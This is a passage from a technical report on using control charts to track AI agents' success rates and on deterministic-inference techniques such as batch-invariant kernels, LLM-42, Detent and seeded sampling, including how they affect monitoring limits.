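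One argument for excluding differences between days from the limits is that the company may want to know about them. If the endpoint is worse on some days, the company could complain, switch providers or postpone important work. Limits that include every difference between days also make it harder to notice a permanent decline in the provider's service.

A company should probably choose the width based on what it would do after an alarm. If it could switch endpoints, it should compute the limits from same-day reruns, and if it couldn't, it should compute them from the daily scores. It can also draw both pairs of limits on one chart. A score between the inner and outer limits then suggests an ordinary dip in the endpoint's performance, and a score beyond the outer limits suggests something more serious.

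The daily scores should come from a baseline long enough to include the differences in question. In the main flight-delay study, all 52 runs of each pairing took place within two days, so the measured standard deviation of 0.0107 can't include changes that happen over weeks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka looked for drift in a later set of runs with a larger model and found that the averages of the first and second halves agreed to four decimal places, but those runs also took only two days.

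There is little other evidence on the size of endpoint differences. Bjarnason and colleagues ran two of their models on their own servers and used Devstral-2 through its developer's hosted service. Devstral-2's standard deviations were 1.1 to 1.7 points, within the range of 0.7 to 1.8 for the self-hosted models. The hosted service evidently did not add much variation, though the models differ in other ways and the rounds may have been close together in time.

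### Limits that move

Helm and colleagues chart a number that describes the behaviour of a whole group of agents, rather than a success rate. They simulated five agents, each with its own memory, that learned by asking one another questions. There were 50 questions, and the correct answers to ten of them changed over time. At each step, the researchers converted the agents' answers into vectors and measured how far apart the answers were, both between agents and between steps. They then reduced these distances to one number per step and drew limits at a chosen number of standard deviations from that number's recent average.

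This number shows only whether the agents are behaving differently, not whether they are doing well. Agents that never updated an existing answer soon settled into constant behaviour, so their chart would have looked stable even as their accuracy on the ten changing questions fell to about 20 percent, the level of guessing. Agents that kept updating their memories were much more accurate on those questions but less steady.

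For agents that learn, moving limits avoided the repeated false alarms that fixed limits produced, but any lasting change eventually becomes part of the moving baseline. Helm and colleagues prove that if the average shifts suddenly and stays there, a chart based on the last w values can detect the shift only during the next w steps. After that, the whole baseline comes from the new level, and alarms are as rare as before the shift. A gradual change is even harder to detect because the limits move with it.

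The same problem would affect a chart of an agent's success rate. On the 500-task panel, a chart with fixed limits takes 21 periods on average to signal a 2-point fall. If the limits were calculated from the latest 20 periods, by then they would be based entirely on data from after the fall, and the chart would have only about a one-in-four chance of ever signalling it. A CUSUM has the same problem if its average also comes from recent data.

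Fixed limits, with a new baseline after each deliberate change, are therefore better for an agent that is supposed to stay the same. Moving limits make sense for an agent that is supposed to learn, but the company should also compare the agent's success rate with a fixed minimum.

All the evidence for moving limits comes from simulations. The proofs assume independent values with a constant distribution, and Helm and colleagues acknowledge that neither their simulation nor real systems meet this assumption. They also calculated the charted number from all the steps at once, including later ones, so the method needs modification before it can be used to monitor agents live.

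### Control charts on working agents

Published examples of control charts on working agents are hard to find. One reason may be the cost of grading. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners working on 86 deployed systems, conducted 20 case studies, and found that 74 percent of production agents depend primarily on human evaluation. A company that pays people to grade each run can't easily repeat a 500-task panel every day, and disagreements between graders would add to W.

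Marginlab's daily tracker for the programming agent Claude Code is close to a control chart. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker ran 50 tasks from SWE-bench Pro every day, flagged statistically significant drops, and combined the results by week and month. With so few tasks, combining results is essential for a steadier reading. If the same 50 tasks are used every day, the agent solves half of them, and reruns account for half the variance, then the three-standard-deviation limits are ±15 points for one day, ±5.7 for a week and ±2.8 for four weeks. Treating a week's results as 350 separate tasks would give limits of ±8.0, which are too wide. These figures leave out any differences between days, so the weekly and monthly limits may need to be wider.

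Daily trackers also need a stricter threshold than most research papers use. A test at the common 5 percent level gives a false alarm about every 20 days, while limits at three standard deviations give one about every 370 days. Watching more agents makes false alarms more frequent, so a company with 20 separate daily charts would see one about every 19 days even at three standard deviations.

A short baseline can easily mislead, as Explyt's nightly benchmark shows. Its overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 over five runs of an unchanged agent, so limits at three standard deviations would be ±2.8 points. Limits based on five runs produce a false alarm on one night in 19 on average, according to the formula from Helm and colleagues. To block faulty releases with such limits, Explyt would do better to run the unchanged agent for a few more weeks before setting them.

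## Can the variation be reduced, and would that narrow the limits?

Engineers can now remove nearly all the variation that comes from the model's server without losing much speed. Reducing run-to-run variation narrows the control limits on a fixed panel. On a live stream, even an agent with no run-to-run variation would need limits as wide as before, unless its average success rate also changed.

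### Fixing the order of addition

Batching changes a model's output because it changes the order in which the server adds numbers. Three kinds of operation in a language model involve long sums, and Thinking Machines Lab kept the order constant in each of them.

The simplest operation is normalisation, which rescales the numbers that represent a token by their typical size. The lab's kernel always computes a token's whole sum on one processor core. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but small batches are quick anyway.

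Matrix multiplication works on blocks of numbers, and standard software picks the block size and the hardware instruction to suit the batch. The lab instead uses one block size and one instruction for every batch, and reports that this runs about 20 percent slower than Nvidia's standard library. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, tested the lab's kernel on one operation from an 8-billion-parameter model and found that its peak speed was 63 percent lower.

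Attention is the hardest of the three. It combines information from all the earlier tokens, so the sum grows with the text, and the server often has to split it among several cores. Standard software divides the sum into however many equal parts will keep the cores busy, so a sum over 1,000 tokens might have four parts of 250 one time and five parts of 200 another. The lab instead fixes the size of the parts, so 1,000 tokens always make three parts of 256 and one of 232.

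The lab also puts a request's stored and new tokens in one continuous layout before adding. Otherwise, the order of addition would depend on how much of the text the server had already processed. With blocks of 32, for example, 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones would fill five blocks if laid out separately, instead of four.

To measure how much batch invariance slows inference, the lab sent 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each to Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The open-source inference engine vLLM took 26 seconds with its default settings and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, 62 percent more than the default.

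LMSYS built these methods into SGLang and in September 2025 reported an average slowdown of 34 percent. LMSYS still called the deterministic mode "significantly slower" and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

By November 2026 the slowdown from deterministic inference had shrunk much further. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, observe that many fast kernels are batch-invariant by themselves, but engines switch between kernels according to the batch. Existing deterministic modes avoid this by using one slow, safe kernel for each operation. Detent keeps the fast kernels and fixes the few values through which the batch affects which kernel runs. It needed to fix six values for Llama-3.1-70B and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

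Detent's median time per output token was 1.01 to 1.22 times that of the standard engine, depending on the workload. In the same tests, SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long as normal, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. The largest ratios come from overloaded servers with growing queues. The comparison also favours Detent because its developers tuned it to each workload. With settings tuned for a different workload, it took up to 4.17 times as long.

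A server can also keep the batch size constant by padding each batch with dummy entries. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) do this with mostly standard kernels. BlockLock always processes 256 slots during generation, so it wastes most of its computation when few requests arrive.

### Checking the tokens afterwards

LLM-42, a system built by Gond and colleagues, lets the server generate tokens in the ordinary way, then checks them by recomputing them in groups of a fixed size. Because the group size is fixed, the check always adds numbers in the same order. If every token matches, the server releases the text. At the first mismatch, it keeps the recomputed token, discards everything after it and continues from there.

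This is practical because a GPU can check many tokens at once much faster than it can generate them one at a time, and because mismatches are rare. In one test, more than half of the requests needed no corrections. One mismatch wastes all the later tokens in its group, so larger groups waste more. The server had to regenerate 6.8 percent of its tokens with groups of 32 tokens and 46 percent with groups of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check small groups from several requests together.

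The main advantage of LLM-42 is that it slows only the requests that need determinism. In one test, a server handled 11 requests at once, one of which needed a reproducible answer. The server produced 931 tokens a second without determinism, 911 with LLM-42 and 415 with SGLang's deterministic mode, which slows every request in the batch.

A company that occasionally runs tests on a server that also handles customers could therefore use LLM-42 with little loss of performance. LLM-42 makes less sense on a server that only runs tests. When all requests needed determinism, Xin and colleagues found that their own copy of LLM-42 had a median response time about four to five times Detent's.

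### Higher precision and larger margins

Computing in FP32 instead of BF16 prevents nearly all numerical divergence, but it doubles memory use and computing time, according to Yuan and colleagues. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged between configurations.

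Higher precision makes divergence unlikely but can't rule it out. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changed tokens in 32,640 FP32 steps, which is compatible with a rate of one change in 11,000 steps. At that rate, an agent that writes tens of thousands of tokens could diverge.

They also tried to make the model itself less sensitive, by fine-tuning small models to keep the top two scores further apart. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

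```
loss = usual loss + λ × max( 0, m − (top score − second score) )
```

Here λ is the weight of the penalty and m is the desired margin. The penalty is zero when the gap is at least m. They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the shifts that batching causes, because a shift of that size could lower the top score while another raises the second.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8 percent of a 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers diverged between batch sizes after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 38.1 percent after fine-tuning with the penalty. The penalty also reduced accuracy from 35.9 to 33.1 percent. Smaller margins reduced accuracy less but prevented fewer divergent answers, and the benefit did not extend to programming problems.

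The penalty would do very little for an agent. The answers averaged about 120 tokens, and if tokens kept changing at the same rate, about 98 percent of 1,000-token texts would still diverge with the penalty. Batch-invariant kernels are a better choice wherever they are available, because the penalty requires retraining, reduces accuracy and offers no guarantee.

### Who can switch determinism on?

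Anyone who runs an open-weight model can now try deterministic serving by changing one setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes this mode, which is still in beta but works on recent Nvidia GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware. Its developers have verified it on models as large as DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b. It also works with random sampling if the user supplies a seed.

It's worth testing a deterministic mode before relying on it. In tests by Xin and colleagues, SGLang's deterministic mode reproduced seeded samples when every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling, but the seeded output changed when another request used greedy decoding or top-p.

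Customers of hosted models can use only the settings the provider offers, and several leading models accept neither a seed nor a temperature of 0. When sampling is random and unseeded, customers would see no difference if the provider used batch-invariant kernels.

Some developers have the necessary kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead, built to make training reproducible and consistent with inference. A provider would have to hold more than the kernels constant to offer customers identical outputs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results when the GPU model, software versions, number format and division of work among GPUs all stayed the same. Keeping all of these the same would be difficult for a provider that spreads traffic over several kinds of machine.

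### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) is easy to apply where the provider allows it, but it doesn't reliably reduce an agent's run-to-run variation and can lower its score. DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent fell from 31.4 to 20.4 percent at temperature 0, while its standard deviation between rounds stayed at 1.0 point.

Bjarnason and colleagues did not use batch-invariant servers, so numerical differences could still make their runs differ. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) combined temperature 0 with batch-invariant inference, which removes variation from both sampling and numerical differences. Reliability improved for OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5, two agents that operate a computer through its screen, but fell for a Qwen agent. Also giving the agents a fixed plan made the Qwen agent's decline smaller, but did not consistently improve reliability over ordinary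 sampling.

A likely reason for the mixed results is that greedy decoding makes a task that sometimes succeeds either always succeed or always fail, depending on the model. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) reports success separately from determinism because a run can be "deterministic and wrong".

### Averaging, voting, retries and training

Averaging several runs narrows the limits on a fixed panel without changing the agent. Yuan and colleagues recommend it when resources allow, with random sampling and error bars. It does not help customers, because each one still gets a single run with the same chance of success as before.

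Voting changes the agent. It attempts the task several times and returns the most common answer. If all wrong answers are the same, a majority of three independent attempts is right with this probability:

```
p_vote = 3p² − 2p³
```

| Chance of success, one attempt | With a vote of three |
|---|---|
| 40% | 35% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 95% | 99% |

Voting moves each task's chance of success away from one half, so it reduces run-to-run variation, but it also lowers the success rate on tasks the agent usually fails. If the wrong answers differ from one another, though, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Voting works best when answers are easy to compare, such as numbers. Two correct repairs to a program rarely have the same text, and voting can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as issuing refunds.

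With checked retries, the agent tries again whenever a test rejects its work. If the test is perfect and the agent gets up to five attempts, its success rate becomes pass@5. That would raise the success rate of DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym from 34.4 to 52.9 percent and that of Devstral-2 in nano-agent from 63.5 to 76.2 percent. Real tests are imperfect, so the gains would be smaller.

On a live stream with 500 new tasks per period, Devstral-2's limits would narrow from ±6.5 to ±5.7 points, while DeepSWE-preview's would widen from ±6.4 to ±6.7. The variance p̄(1−p̄) is largest at a success rate of 50 percent, so an improvement narrows the limits only if the new rate is further from 50 percent than the old one.

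Training can make an agent more consistent by turning occasional successes into usual ones, but only someone with access to the model's weights can do it. The reinforcement learning that Milletarì and Kundu studied had roughly this effect. As with retries, how training changes live-stream limits depends on the resulting average.

### What full determinism would do to the limits

Suppose a company removed every source of variation, including those in the tools, the simulated user and the grader. Each task would then always succeed or always fail, so its success probability p would be 1 or 0. That makes p(1−p) equal to 0 for every task, so the within-task variance W would also be 0.

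The between-task variance B would not stay the same. Since W + B always equals p̄(1−p̄), B would grow by exactly as much as W shrank if the average success rate p̄ were unchanged:

```
                          now                      fully deterministic
W                         average of p(1 − p)      0
B                         p̄(1 − p̄) − W             p̄(1 − p̄)
fixed panel, variance     W/N                      0
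new tasks, variance       p̄(1 − p̄)/N               p̄(1 − p̄)/N
```

The limits on a live stream would therefore be as wide as before. An agent with a 40 percent chance of solving a task would instead always solve it or always fail it, but the company wouldn't know which until the task arrived. If the agent could solve 40 percent of such tasks, the number of successes in a day would vary as much as if it had a 40 percent chance on each one.

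For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, with an average of 34.4 percent, the limits would change as follows:

| Tasks in each period | Limits now | Limits if fully deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed panel of 500, one run each | ±4.5 | 0 |
| 500 new tasks, one run each | ±6.4 | ±6.4 |
| 50 new tasks, five runs each | ±15.6 | ±20.2 |
| 100 new questions, each asked by five customers | ±11 | ±14 |

In the last two rows, determinism makes the limits *wider*. Random variation now partly averages out over five runs of a task, but five identical runs would contain no more information than one. If five customers sent exactly the same question, they would all get the same answer, good or bad.

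Retrying a deterministic agent also doesn't help unless each retry uses a different seed or prompt. Otherwise an agent that fails a task will fail it again, so its pass@5 equals its single-run success rate.

#### Does the average stay the same?

The argument assumes that determinism does not change the average success rate. This seems nearly true for batch-invariant serving. Xin and colleagues gave the 1,319 GSM8K test problems to Qwen3-30B-A3B with greedy decoding at three levels of server load. With the standard engine, the load changed the text of 790 answers and the final result of 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent. SGLang's deterministic mode gave the same text at every load and scored 93.6 percent. However, these were short answers to fairly easy problems, and long agent runs might behave differently.

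Greedy decoding can violate the assumption. In nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview's limits for 500 new tasks would narrow from ±6.2 to ±5.4 points at temperature 0, but only because the agent fails more often. A company that judged a remedy by the width of its live-stream limits would mistake this worse performance for an improvement.

### Small changes to the input

A deterministic agent gives the same result only when the input is exactly the same, which is rare outside a test. An agent that prepares a report every night gets a new date and new figures each time. Even on a fixed panel, a prompt that includes the date changes every day.

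Such changes can bring the variation back. For a deterministic agent, we can redefine p as the share of a task's harmless variants on which it succeeds, where the variants differ in details such as the date, the wording or the order of files in a listing. If an agent solves a task in half of its random runs, changing the date may well change the outcome, because two trajectories can separate after a single different token. If it solves the task in all of its random runs, a new date will probably not matter.

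Joshi and colleagues report that models that seemed perfectly reliable on the standard wording of an instruction often failed when the wording or order changed. Their tests did not involve long agent runs, and paraphrasing an instruction is a bigger change than changing a date, so the size of the effect for agents is still unknown.

Detent's outputs stay the same only while the server's tuned settings do. With the settings that Xin and colleagues chose for light traffic, the server adds some numbers in a different order than with those chosen for heavy traffic, so retuning the server can change the text.

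If harmless changes redrew every outcome in every period, the fixed panel would behave as it did before determinism, and DeepSWE-preview's limits would return to ±4.5 points. If they redrew only some outcomes, the limits would be between 0 and ±4.5 points. The company would have to hold the date, files, web pages and tool replies constant to get the full benefit, which would make the panel less like the agent's real work.

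### A panel with no variance

With limits of zero width, one changed result in 500 raises an alarm, which helps detect unannounced changes. If a provider replaces a model or a tool starts returning different data, a deterministic panel will probably show the change in the next round, even if the success rate has not fallen.

However, the alarm does not indicate whether the agent got worse. Suppose the company corrects a spelling mistake in DeepSWE-preview's prompt, and this redraws the outcome of every task without making any of them harder. The new and old scores are then two independent draws, and their difference has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The chance that the score stays exactly the same is about 4 percent, so an alarm is almost certain even though the correction did no harm.

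To tell whether a change did harm, the company would need limits of three times 2.1, or ±6.4 points, around the old score. These are wider than the ±4.5 points it had when the agent varied, because it could average many rounds of the varying agent to find the centre line. Repeating the old deterministic agent gives the same score each time, so the company still has only a single draw.

A comparison of two deterministic agents can be misleading in the same way. If one scores 3 points higher than the other, it will do so on every rerun, but the gap may still be due to luck and disappear with slightly different prompts. The repeated result shows which agent is better only if the company cares solely about the exact inputs in the test.

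Counting the tasks whose results changed in each direction helps show whether a change was harmless, because a harmless change should turn about as many passes into failures as failures into passes. In the spelling example, about 112 of the 500 results would change, and the two counts would usually be within 21 of each other. McNemar's test makes this comparison formally. Xin and colleagues used it to compare Detent with SGLang's deterministic mode, which ran the same Qwen model with different kernels. Detent solved seven more of the 1,319 problems, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.14).

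A better solution is to keep random sampling but fix the seeds. The company could run the panel with ten recorded seeds to get ten different rounds that it can reproduce exactly. While nothing changes, one round a day is enough to check that the results are the same. After an alarm, the company would run all ten seeds and compare the new average with the old one. The limits for that comparison would be about ±2 points, assuming that the change redraws every outcome. This method works only where the company controls the seed, which it can't do with many hosted models.

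### The dispute over determinism

The case for determinism is strongest in debugging. An engineer who can replay a failed run exactly can change one thing and see whether the failure goes away. If the agent varies from run to run, the failure may disappear even if the change didn't fix it.

Reproducible output also helps auditors. If an inference provider claims to have run a certain model, an auditor with the same model, hardware and settings can repeat the request and compare the output bit by bit. To audit an agent, they would also need a record of every tool's replies, because the model's later text depends on those replies.

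The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's attempts and another updates the model, and the two often calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In the ordinary setup that Xin and colleagues tested, only 1.0 to 47.7 percent of these probabilities matched exactly. In a training recipe already known to be unstable, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 29.2 to 8.5 percent between steps 299 and 500 with the standard engine. With Detent, the two programs matched exactly and training stayed stable. Each result comes from a single training run. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse and could prevent it either by making the probabilities identical or by applying a standard statistical correction, so determinism isn't the only solution.

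*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi and colleagues, January 2026) argues against forcing a language model to give the same answer on every run. It argues that a model defines a probability distribution over answers, and that one fixed answer hides how wide this distribution is. In the paper's experiments, single greedy answers misrepresented what the models could do and made rare dangerous outputs look rarer than they were. Making every attempt the same also removed the benefit of comparing several lines of reasoning. Joshi and colleagues would prefer systems whose distribution of outputs stays stable, even if individual outputs differ.

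Missing rare failures is a serious risk for agents. If an agent deletes the wrong files in 1 percent of runs, a single deterministic test has a 99 percent chance of missing the failure, and repeating the test won't help. With 300 independent samples, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is 95 percent.

But most of these objections are to greedy decoding and to tests that look at one output. Batch-invariant serving with seeded sampling lets a tester draw 300 different samples and then replay the one in which the agent deleted the files. Joshi and colleagues themselves call exact reproducibility "extremely valuable" for debugging, regression testing and some scientific audits. They disagree with supporters of deterministic inference less than their paper's subtitle, *Why Deterministic Inference Kills*, suggests.

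One of their objections does apply to a deterministic service that customers use directly. An attacker who finds a prompt that makes the model misbehave can rely on it to work every time. A provider could prevent this by drawing a new seed for each request, and could record the seeds privately so that an auditor could still replay the run.
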